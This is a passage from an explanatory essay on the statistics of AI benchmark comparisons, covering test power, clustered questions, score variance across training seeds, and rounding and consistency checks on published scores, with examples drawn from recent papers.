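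$$\text{minimum detectable difference} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, uses this formula for each of its comparisons. It gives the following values, in percentage points:

| Questions | 5% disagreement | 10% | 25% |
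|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 12,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

To find a true half-point gain reliably, with 10% disagreement and one answer per question, a test would need about 31,000 questions.

The formula is an approximation and is inaccurate for very small tests. With 30 questions, the exact version of McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level unless the models disagree on at least six. If they disagree on exactly six, all six have to favour the same model, which is a gap of 20 points.

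When a test has low power, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. The video audit warns that, for one group of methods, "no significant difference" on 200 questions "establishes very little". The same problem arises when researchers divide a benchmark into parts. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items but only about 26 per language. At 25% disagreement and a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference is 9.5 points on the whole set and 33.5 on a single language. *PolyRoute* sensibly doesn't rank systems by language.

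Published figures for the "minimum detectable effect" don't always mean the same thing. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compares two ways of giving a chatbot a memory. The two systems agreed on 1,473 of 1,985 questions, leaving only the other 512 as evidence of a difference between them. The paper reports a smallest detectable lead of 2.2 points on all the questions and 9.4 on a group of 108. Those figures match 1.96 standard errors, without the extra 0.84 needed for 80% power, so a true lead of that size would go undetected about half the time. With 80% power, the figures would be about 3.1 and 13.5.

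When a model answers each question several times, the calculation needs the two parts of the variance instead of $d$. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance between questions of the models' average gap, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the evaluation noise of each model, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. In his example, finding a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and from this he recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

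In that example, $\omega^2$ should be 1/12, not 1/9, given the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models, so the test needs 727 questions. His assumption of no evaluation noise matters more. If each model gives one sampled answer per question, and its chance of success is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are 1/6 each and the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions. Sampling ten answers per question reduces it to about 1,000. The recommendation is therefore reasonable for evaluations that average many answers per question, but too low for those that take only one.

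### How small tests exaggerate gains

Researchers knew of this problem before today's chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

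| GLUE test | Questions | Detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The three smallest tests were too small to reliably detect the gains claimed on them, but the larger ones were adequate. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half would have been significant. These figures are rough because the team had to use the behaviour of ten other models to predict how often the compared models disagreed.

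A test with low power can miss real improvements, and it exaggerates the ones it detects. Card and colleagues consider a test of 500 questions and a new model that is truly 2 points better than the old one, where only one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error is 1.4 points, so a measured lead must be about 2.8 points or more to be significant. The true lead is smaller than that, so the result is significant only when chance raises the measured lead. This happens about a quarter of the time, and the significant leads average almost 4 points, 1.9 times the true lead. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the significant leads average only 1.1 times the true lead.

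A significance test on a small benchmark can therefore correctly identify the better method even when the measured gap is a misleading estimate of how much better it is. Occasionally, the weaker method gets a significant lead by chance.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or translate the same question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong, so the test provides less information than one with the same number of independent questions.

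Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group of questions to the variance. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.62 against 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%.

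If every group has $m$ questions and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a score varies when test problems share templates. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on them. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the problems came from ten templates, with ten problems from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

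The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the formula predicts a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation. Qiu measured an increase of about 3.5-fold. The measured increase was larger because 100 templates were a large share of those available, which made the first kind of draw unusually stable.

Grouping isn't always this serious. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, but the correlation within a project was about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

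Both sets of measurements are for one model's score. In a paired comparison, grouping matters if one model's *lead* is larger in some groups than in others, and Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for that case. Wang's rule of thumb doesn't correct for groups, so it can be too optimistic on tests like DROP.

### If the questions are fixed

A researcher might object that the 500 questions were not a random sample, that every model answered the same ones, and that the new method did better on them.

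This is correct if the claim concerns only those questions. Wang's examples are important open problems and a driving theory test whose questions are public. A model that solved just one famous open problem would have proved its ability. For such claims, only evaluation noise matters, and collecting enough answers to each question can reduce it almost to zero. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full publication behind NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, the usual interval, based on the spread of results across questions, is too wide for benchmark accuracy on a fixed set.

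Survey statisticians express the same idea with a correction factor. If a test contains $n$ of the $N$ questions that matter, the sampling variance is multiplied by $1 - n/N$, so it is zero when the test contains all of them.

The objection fails if a paper claims that its new method is better at mathematics or programming. That claim covers many questions that aren't on the test, so $n/N$, the fraction of them that the test includes, is close to zero and the finite-population correction has almost no effect. The lack of random sampling doesn't support the objection either. Miller presents the larger population of questions as hypothetical, but a hand-picked set could represent it worse than a random sample would, and the standard error doesn't measure that additional risk.

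McNemar's test also works without assuming that the questions come from a larger population. It checks whether, on the questions where the models differ, coin tosses could just as well have decided which model was right. Wang shows that this gives nearly the same result as imagining a fresh sample of questions. With a split of 26 to 25, a researcher who regards the 500 questions as fixed can say that the new method's model got one more of them right, but has little reason to expect it to win on the next 500.

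## How much does a score change when the same method is trained again?

In published experiments, the standard deviation of scores between models that differ only in their seeds ranges from less than a tenth of a point to 18 points. Using more questions and more answers gives a better estimate of how good one model is, but it doesn't measure this variation between training runs.

### What a new seed changes

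A training program goes through the examples in small batches, and after each batch it changes the model's parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved the model's results on that batch. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the seed sets the starting value of every parameter. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, so nearly all the parameters start from known values and the seed sets only those of any newly added parts. In both cases, the seed also sets the order of the examples. Some programs use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part, and the seed determines which part.

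Small differences between runs grow because each parameter update depends on all the earlier ones. After one batch, two runs have slightly different parameters, so the same example would then change them in slightly different ways. After thousands of batches, the two models are usually about equally good on average, but they get different questions right.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, then averaged the models' predictions. They found that three models together predicted unseen text better than their estimate for the best single model of any size trained with the same data and recipe. Averaging identical models would not have improved the predictions. Changing only the starting parameters, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit, so either change is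 enough to produce a substantially different model.

In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training material. It writes answers, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a way of reusing earlier successful answers, builds on a common algorithm called GRPO. At each step the model writes eight answers to each of 512 problems, and GRPO compares each answer's grade with the average for its group of eight. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem gets at least one of eight answers right about a third of the time. One run may therefore learn from a problem that another run doesn't learn from at the same step, and the two runs then use slightly different models to write the next answers.

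### What one run of each method can show

Suppose that a new method and its baseline are equally good, and that the scores of models trained by either one follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the chance that the new method leads by at least $\Delta$ points is

$$P(\text{lead} \ge \Delta) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

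where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Standard deviation between training runs | Lead of 0.5 points or more | 1 point or more | 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 2 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 4 | 46% | 43% | 36% |

If scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point across training runs, a change that has no effect will score at least a point higher than the baseline in about 24% of single-run comparisons, and at least a point lower in another 24%. Testing both models on more questions would not lower these percentages. One run per method gives no estimate of $\sigma$, so a reader can't tell which row of the table applies.

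### Early measurements

Reimers and Gurevych trained about 50,000 networks for *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017), a year before their paper on false positives. The networks did sequence tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence, for instance as part of a person's name. With two then-recent systems for recognising names, changing only the seed moved the score by about one percentage point, enough to make the same system look state-of-the-art or mediocre.

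In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, then the standard model for fine-tuning, hundreds of times on each of four tasks from the GLUE collection. They changed only the random seeds across the 2,100 runs. The starting values of the parameters added for fine-tuning and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation in scores. On the small datasets, many runs went wrong partway through training and never recovered.

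In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues examined what could change if a researcher repeated a whole project: the starting parameters, the order of the data, the choice of training and test examples, and the settings found by search, such as the size of each parameter change. All of these noticeably affected the results, and the choice of data generally had the largest effect. Training again with a new seed therefore shows only part of the possible variation.

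### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder sequel, SuperGLUE. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 points, depending on the task. The paper labels these figures as variance, but its formula is for standard deviation.

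They also measured how often two of the five models gave the same answer to a question, and this helps to explain the range. If retraining changed the answers to different questions independently, the formula for evaluation noise would apply here too, with $p_i$ as a newly trained model's chance of getting question $i$ right. For a task with $n$ questions and two possible answers, where two models disagree on an average share $d$ of the questions, this gives a standard deviation of

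$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

The last column of the next table applies this formula to eight of the tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Test questions | Mean accuracy | Measured standard deviation | Expected from independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 92.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 94.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 277 | 84.0 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
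| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 90.3 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 1,200 | 68.4 | 2.83 | 0.9 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 4,848 | 79.0 | 12.21 | 0.5 |
| COPA | 400 | 100 | 73.2 | 12.83 | 4.0 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,500 | 500 | 69.6 | 18.22 | 1.7 |

The formula is almost exactly right on QQP, QNLI and MRPC. The QQP score is steady mainly because the test has so many questions. Two of the models still give different answers to 4% of them (about 1,600), but these differences nearly cancel out in the score.

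In the last four rows, the models' answers changed together, most likely because some runs failed outright. For the SuperGLUE version of RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, two runs near 50% (no better than guessing) and three near 84% would give about the reported mean and standard deviation. For MultiRC, one failed run out of five would be enough to explain the reported figures. A standard deviation of 18 points is misleading in such a case, because any two runs differ by either a point or two or about 35 points. The bell-curve table above doesn't apply either. If the baseline's only run failed, almost any other method will appear to beat it by a huge margin.

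RTE appears in the table twice, with nearly the same number of training examples, but scores varied almost 40 times as much in one version as in the other. The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, was twice as high in the version that varied more. The higher rate may have caused the failures, though the paper doesn't test this. Scores tended to vary more on tasks with smaller training sets, but the correlation between training set size and standard deviation was only −0.25.

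Zhou and colleagues also tested the folk belief that 42 is a lucky seed. Seed 42 did no better across the tasks than the other four seeds.

### When one run in three goes wrong

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and its tasks require only a single label. The Greek study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem with a model of about 35 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. The team had spent weeks comparing training datasets before they retrained one configuration with two more seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding.

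The standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points. The paper gives the sampling error of a test this size as ±3.4 points and describes training noise as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times that. Retraining overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Detecting even the largest of the effects involved, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per method.

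The low score came almost entirely from the logic part of the test. The overall score is the mean of the mathematics, common sense and logic scores. The low run scored 35.6 on logic, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. Without logic, the three runs average 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6. The logic puzzles have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and in one of the study's models, changing the seed cut the share of "true" puzzles answered correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%. That model had started answering "unknown" instead, which the authors interpret as a new default answer rather than a loss of ability. The low run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

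Changing the seed can therefore change a behavior that strongly affects the score. The same three models differed little on other measures. All three reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were between 132 and 152 words.

The figure of 4.4 is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points. For any three runs, the interval goes from about half the measured value to more than six times it, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Another experiment in the paper suggests that 4.4 is too high as a general figure. Three models trained with the same recipe on different selections of the data scored 69.5, 69.5 and 69.0. If the standard deviation were 4.4, three scores would be that close together less than once in a hundred times. Most runs may be quite repeatable, with an occasional one that goes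 badly wrong, and the paper explains the results from its three seeds in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning

*DyJR* trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each of four methods and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. On five of these, the models answered each question 256 times. With that many answers, evaluation noise on a 30-question AIME set can't exceed about 0.6 points, so most of any larger spread comes from training. The standard deviation over a method's three runs was between 0.2 and 2.6 points on single benchmarks.

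The paper prints every run of two older methods, Ex-GRPO and RLEP. With three runs of each, a researcher who trained each method once could have ended up with any of nine pairings:

| Benchmark | Ex-GRPO, three runs | RLEP, three runs | Pairings in which Ex-GRPO leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 21.7, 22.5, 22.4 | 23.0, 22.7, 22.0 | 2 of 9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.4, 8.5, 11.1 | 10.8, 9.1, 12.3 | 3 of 9 |
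| Beyond AIME | 11.6, 12.9, 9.6 | 10.6, 11.1, 11.1 | 6 of 9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 32.8, 33.0, 33.2 | 28.9, 29.3, 27.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Average of all six | 32.8, 32.6, 32.4 | 31.8, 32.0, 31.7 | 9 of 9 |

On HMMT, comparing one run of each method could have shown Ex-GRPO ahead by 2.0 points or RLEP ahead by 3.8. On the six-benchmark average, Ex-GRPO scores higher whichever runs are compared.

Luck partly cancels across benchmarks, as it does across the tasks within one. If the six benchmarks varied independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_6$, their mean would have a standard deviation of

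$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_6^2}$$

For the methods in the paper, this is 0.4 to 0.6 points. The measured values were lower, 0.2 to 0.3 points, but three runs could easily give too low a figure by chance.

Another group's results support the higher range. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with three seeds, using GRPO and their own extension of it. The standard deviation of the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, three of which *DyJR* did not use, was 0.40 to 0.60 points. Half a point is therefore a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation for such averages, at least for small models. With that standard deviation and three runs of each method, *DyJR*'s lead of 1.5 points over Ex-GRPO is still more than three standard errors.

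The gains that Fu and colleagues report also hold up when the methods are trained again. Across three seeds, their method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the smaller model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 with the larger. These gains vary less than the variation in the scores would lead us to expect. Both methods used the same seeds, so their scores may have risen and fallen together, though with three pairs it could be luck. Some smaller differences in the same paper can't be separated from training noise. In its main table, plain GRPO and two rival methods average 48.4, 48.5 and 48.7 with the smaller model, which is too close to rank them when training noise is half a point.

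### Pretraining

Pretraining runs are expensive, so few people repeat them. The largest public set of repeats is *PolyPythias*, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. They retrained five models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each and compared the new runs with the originals. New seeds changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. Training generally followed a very similar course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlier runs.

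*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studies models of up to 7 billion parameters that train briefly on artificial bracket sequences before they see any ordinary text. The researchers ran most configurations once, but for one mixture of training text they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without this warm-up under three random seeds. Each run on ordinary text took over 1,100 hours of GPU time.

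| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-benchmark average without the warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Gain on the ten-benchmark average | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Gain on HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gain on OpenBookQA (science questions) | +1.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gain on BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The average barely changes between seeds, and the gain of almost 2 points is far larger than that variation. Some individual tests are much less reliable. With the first seed, the warm-up appears to help on OpenBookQA as much as it does on average, but the other two seeds show almost no gain. On BLiMP, the model without the warm-up scored between 79.7 and 81.3, a spread larger than any of the three gains, and the gain changed sign between seeds.

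Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the improvement to better retrieval of earlier parts of a text, which they measured by how well a model repeats a list of nouns. The effect on retrieval also depended on the seed. The warm-up helped with two of the three seeds, most of all with the first, and hurt slightly with the other. They acknowledge this and base their explanation on the wider set of experiments, in which retrieval improved for all 12 combinations of model size and training text. Most of those are single runs, but it is unlikely that all 12 would improve by chance.

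These scores are already smoother than those in most papers, because each is an average over six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the second half of training). A score from the final checkpoint alone depends partly on when training happened to stop. In half of the 12 combinations, the warm-up's effect on BLiMP was positive at the final checkpoint and negative in the six-checkpoint average, or the reverse. On the ten-benchmark average, both methods always showed an effect in the same direction. In a longer run, the warm-up lowered the BLiMP score by 0.7 points after 84 billion tokens and by 15.5 after 100 billion, while the ten-benchmark average stayed higher with the warm-up throughout.

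Loss is a steadier measure than most benchmark scores. It is the average penalty that a model incurs for giving too little probability to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss is better. Every token in the test text contributes to it, and a slight change in probability changes it slightly, whereas a benchmark answer flips from right to wrong all at once. Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that a training recipe could reach with ever larger models. Their estimates varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. One recipe had an estimated limit of 3.43 and averaging many models had one of 3.34, so the difference of 0.09 is well clear of the noise. (The 0.02 is the variation in an extrapolated limit, not in the loss of any one model.)

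In pretraining, training noise is small for loss and for averages over many benchmarks, at least up to 3 billion parameters. It can be large for a single benchmark, and it is largest in fine-tuning on little data, where a run may fail altogether. The leading commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments, so we can only guess how much a second pretraining run would change their scores.

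### Repeated runs that share a data order

A standard deviation across seeds measures only the variation that comes from what the seeds changed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) trained a model that answers questions about images. Image tokens skip most of the model's later layers, which makes it faster. The paper used three seeds for its main method and for a slower variant. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the main method scored 64.7 ± 0.1 and the variant 63.5 ± 0.2. The 1.2-point gap is more than five times the standard deviation these figures imply for the difference between one run of each.

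However, the paper warns in its captions that a "shared-shuffle artefact" affects the standard deviations. Apparently all three runs used the training examples in the same order, which the paper says kept the final training losses of the different seeds close together. The ± figures therefore leave out any variation that a different order would have caused, so the gap on ScienceQA is less certain than it looks.

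How much variation a fixed data order hides depends on the experiment. If data order and starting parameters contribute equally to the variance, as Dodge and colleagues found for BERT, fixing the order reduces the standard deviation by about 29%. It could reduce it much more in a fine-tuning run where few of the starting values are random. Readers often can't tell from a paper what varied between runs, because "three seeds" may mean that everything random changed or only one part of it. Even when everything random in the program changes, the runs normally share one training dataset and one set of tuned settings, so the spread doesn't include the variation from data and tuning that Bouthillier and colleagues measured.

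## What can rounding hide or invent?

Authors round scores before printing them, which can add error to the gap between two scores, separate from any error due to training, random answers or the choice of questions. A printed 84 can stand for anything from 83.5 to 84.5, and a printed 85 for anything from 84.5 to 85.5, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2 points.

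If authors round two scores to the nearest unit $u$, each can be off by up to $u/2$ and their difference by up to $u$. With one decimal, the difference is uncertain by 0.1 points either way. The typical error is smaller, because both scores are rarely off by the maximum in opposite directions. If every rounding error is equally likely, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41\,u$$

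or about 0.04 points for scores with one decimal.

Rounding often loses no information on short tests. A model that answers each of 500 questions once can only score a multiple of 0.2, so a score of 84.2 means exactly 421 correct answers. With up to 1,000 questions, a reader can always recover the count from a one-decimal percentage. The uncertainty of 0.1 points applies to longer tests and to averages over several runs or benchmarks.

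### Ties and near-ties

Rounded to one decimal place, scores of 84.449 and 84.451 become 84.4 and 84.5, so a difference of 0.002 points appears as 0.1. Scores of 84.36 and 84.44 both become 84.4, which hides a difference forty times as large. A table that bolds the best rounded score would bold one number in the first pair and both in the second.

Rounding two scores in the same way can't reverse their order. But a table that mixes precisions can show the wrong order, for instance when it includes a baseline copied from an older paper. If that paper printed 84 and the new method scores 84.3, the baseline may have scored 84.4. Rounding conventions also differ. A model with 337 correct answers out of 400 scores 84.25, which some software rounds up to 84.3 and other software rounds to the even digit, 84.2, so two identical results can look different.

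*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a program that tests a paper's claims against the numbers in its tables. To allow for rounding, ARATest leaves a comparison undecided if the gap is smaller than half a unit in the last digit of the less precise number, and it never ranks two equal printed values. The rule is slightly too lenient when the numbers differ in precision. It accepts 84.5 as higher than 84, although 84.5 could be rounded from 84.46 and 84 from 84.49. He, Liu and Chen also point out that a difference that passes this check may still not be statistically significant.

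### How many digits are worth keeping?

The decimals in a score of 84.43 mean little if another sample of questions would have changed the first decimal. Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012 are worth reporting?*, recommends rounding a mean to the decimal place of the first non-zero digit of its standard error, or at most the second.

Clymo derived the rule by simulation. In one example, he drew 8,000 values at random from a bell curve with a mean of 39.615 and a standard error of 1.33. The units digit was informative, since 9 came up 2,309 times and 4 only 10 times. In the tenths place, every digit came up between 751 and 851 times, close to the 800 expected if the digit were random. A refinement of the rule for choosing between the two places is to divide the mean by its standard error and keep the extra digit only if the result begins with 1, 2 or 3.

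For Test X in the invented table, the three scores are 84.2, 83.6 and 84.4, with standard errors of about 1.6 points. By Clymo's rule, all three should be printed as 84.

In his separate table for percentages, Clymo recommends rounding to the nearest 2 points for 21 to 50 observations and to whole points for 51 to 100, but he allows one decimal place for 101 or more. At 50% accuracy, the standard error doesn't fall below one point until a test has 2,500 questions, so the table allows a decimal place with far fewer questions than the first version of his rule would. He also notes that his analysis covers only precision, and that bias may often affect a mean more.

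### Sums done on rounded numbers

Many figures in a paper are calculated from other figures, and if those were rounded first, the rounding errors carry over. Suppose a model scores 70.04, 60.04 and 50.08 on three benchmarks. The average is 60.05, which rounds to 60.1. Averaging the rounded scores (70.0, 60.0 and 50.1) gives 60.03, which rounds to 60.0. When scores are rounded to one decimal place, averaged and rounded again, the result can be off by up to 0.1 points, and the difference between two such averages by up to 0.2.

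Relative percentages can magnify rounding error. If a method cuts a model's error rate from 2.1% to 1.9%, researchers may report "10% fewer errors". The unrounded rates could be 2.05% and 1.95%, a reduction of 5%, or 2.15% and 1.85%, a reduction of 14%.

A study by He and colleagues found that calculating a value from two rounded ones can make a claim impossible to check. They examined 243 claims in 33 research records, most of them compiled from published papers, and could turn 54 into tests that matched the original claim and had the necessary data. Of these, 32 held, eight failed and 14 remained undecided. Seven of the undecided claims agreed with every printed number but depended on such a calculation.

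One gain was 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 − 57.3. Rounding leaves each score uncertain by up to 0.05, so the difference is uncertain by up to 0.1, but a reader would take "21.8" to mean a gain between 21.75 and 21.85. If the rounding errors are random, the true gain falls in that range about three times out of four. Only the unrounded results or a new experiment could show whether it does. An uncertainty of 0.1 hardly matters for a gain of almost 22 points, but it is half of a claimed gain of 0.2.

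Tracking the rounding error can also rule out rounding as the cause of a discrepancy. The paper on APT, a method for pruning language models (removing parameters they can do without), reports that APT trains one model 8.4 times as fast as a rival method does. The times in its table are 5,128.3 and 592.1. Allowing for rounding, their ratio lies between 8.660 and 8.662, but a printed 8.4 requires a ratio between 8.35 and 8.45. The claimed speed-up matches a coarser table in an earlier version of the paper. Another paper reports an average gain of 3.14 points, but its table gives 2.44. AI agents did the checking, and both papers' authors confirmed the errors.

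### Scores that a single run cannot produce

A single run over 500 questions can score 84.2% or 84.4%, but not 84.3%, which would require 421.5 correct answers. A reported 84.3% could be the average of two runs, one with 421 correct answers and one with 422. It could also come from leaving out two questions, since 420 out of 498 rounds to 84.3%, or it could be a mistake. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers, and 9.3% of the errors it detected were in tables or figures.

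Chen and Pang report that a small model scored 76.67 on a 500-problem test under the any-of-eight rule. A single pass could give 76.6 or 76.8, but not 76.67. Three passes with 383, 383 and 384 solved problems average 76.67, so they probably averaged three evaluations, just as they averaged three training seeds.

Psychologists call this check the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed it for studies with few participants and whole-number answers. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can be 3.48 but not 3.47. Researchers call a failure an "inconsistency" because the test doesn't show whether the cause was a typing error or fraud.

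The test becomes less useful as the number of graded answers grows:

| Graded answers | Smallest step (points) | One-decimal scores that are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.33 | 97% |
| 164 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 240 (30 questions, 8 answers each) | 0.42 | 76% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 960 (30 questions, 32 answers each) | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.10 or less | none |

A reported accuracy can be checked by testing whether any whole number of correct answers would round to it. On a 500-question test, only half of all one-decimal percentages are possible, so a score made up at random would pass half the time. On a test with several thousand questions, every one-decimal percentage is possible, so the check needs a second decimal.

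A score that no single run could give also makes it harder to calculate significance from published figures. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, assume that such scores are averages over several runs and replace each with the nearest score that a single run could give. This makes the calculation possible but leaves out the extra evidence from the other runs.

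### Checking several scores together

Papers on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, often report several scores for the same predictions. These scores constrain one another, which allows a stricter test. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents a free program that takes the printed scores, their rounding uncertainty and a description of the experiment, and checks whether the experiment could have produced those scores.

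The simplest case has two categories, with $p$ positive and $n$ negative test items. As Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, explain, the program looks for whole numbers $tp$ (positives classified correctly) and $tn$ (negatives classified correctly) that satisfy

$$\hat v_s - \epsilon \;\le\; f_s(tp, tn, p, n) \;\le\; \hat v_s + \epsilon$$

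for every reported score $s$ at once. Here $\hat v_s$ is the printed value, $f_s$ is the formula for that score, and $\epsilon$ is half a unit of the last decimal place, or a full unit if the authors may have cut off digits instead of rounding. If no pair of whole numbers works, either the scores or the assumed description of the experiment must be wrong. For scores averaged over several test sets there are too many combinations to try one by one, so the program uses integer programming, a method for solving systems of constraints in whole numbers.

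Kovács and Fazekas give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. A classifier gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 0.4894. If a paper printed the accuracy as 0.8474, the test would reject it, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,100 gives that figure. An accuracy of 0.8473 is possible on its own, with 932 correct answers. But a sensitivity of 0.81 means 81 correct positives, which leaves 851 correct negatives and gives an F1 score of 0.4909, so the accuracy can't be 0.8473 if the other two reported scores are right.

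The method's largest application was to programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers had published hundreds of these programs, according to *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), and many papers ranked them by their scores on the same 20 test images. In each image, the retina fills a disc in the middle of a rectangular frame. Some researchers scored only the pixels inside the disc, while others scored the whole frame, and papers usually didn't specify which. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc, and they are easy to classify because they contain no vessels. A program that is 95% accurate inside the disc and perfect outside it scores 96.5% on the whole frame, 1.5 points higher than the same program scores on the disc alone.

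The two methods imply different numbers of negative pixels, so the consistency test could often distinguish them. About 30% of the scores fitted neither assumption, and the rest fitted exactly one. Fazekas and Kovács analyzed more than 100 papers and found that almost all of them ranked algorithms using scores that weren't comparable. They also derived a correction that makes the whole-frame scores comparable with the others, and used it to produce a new ranking.

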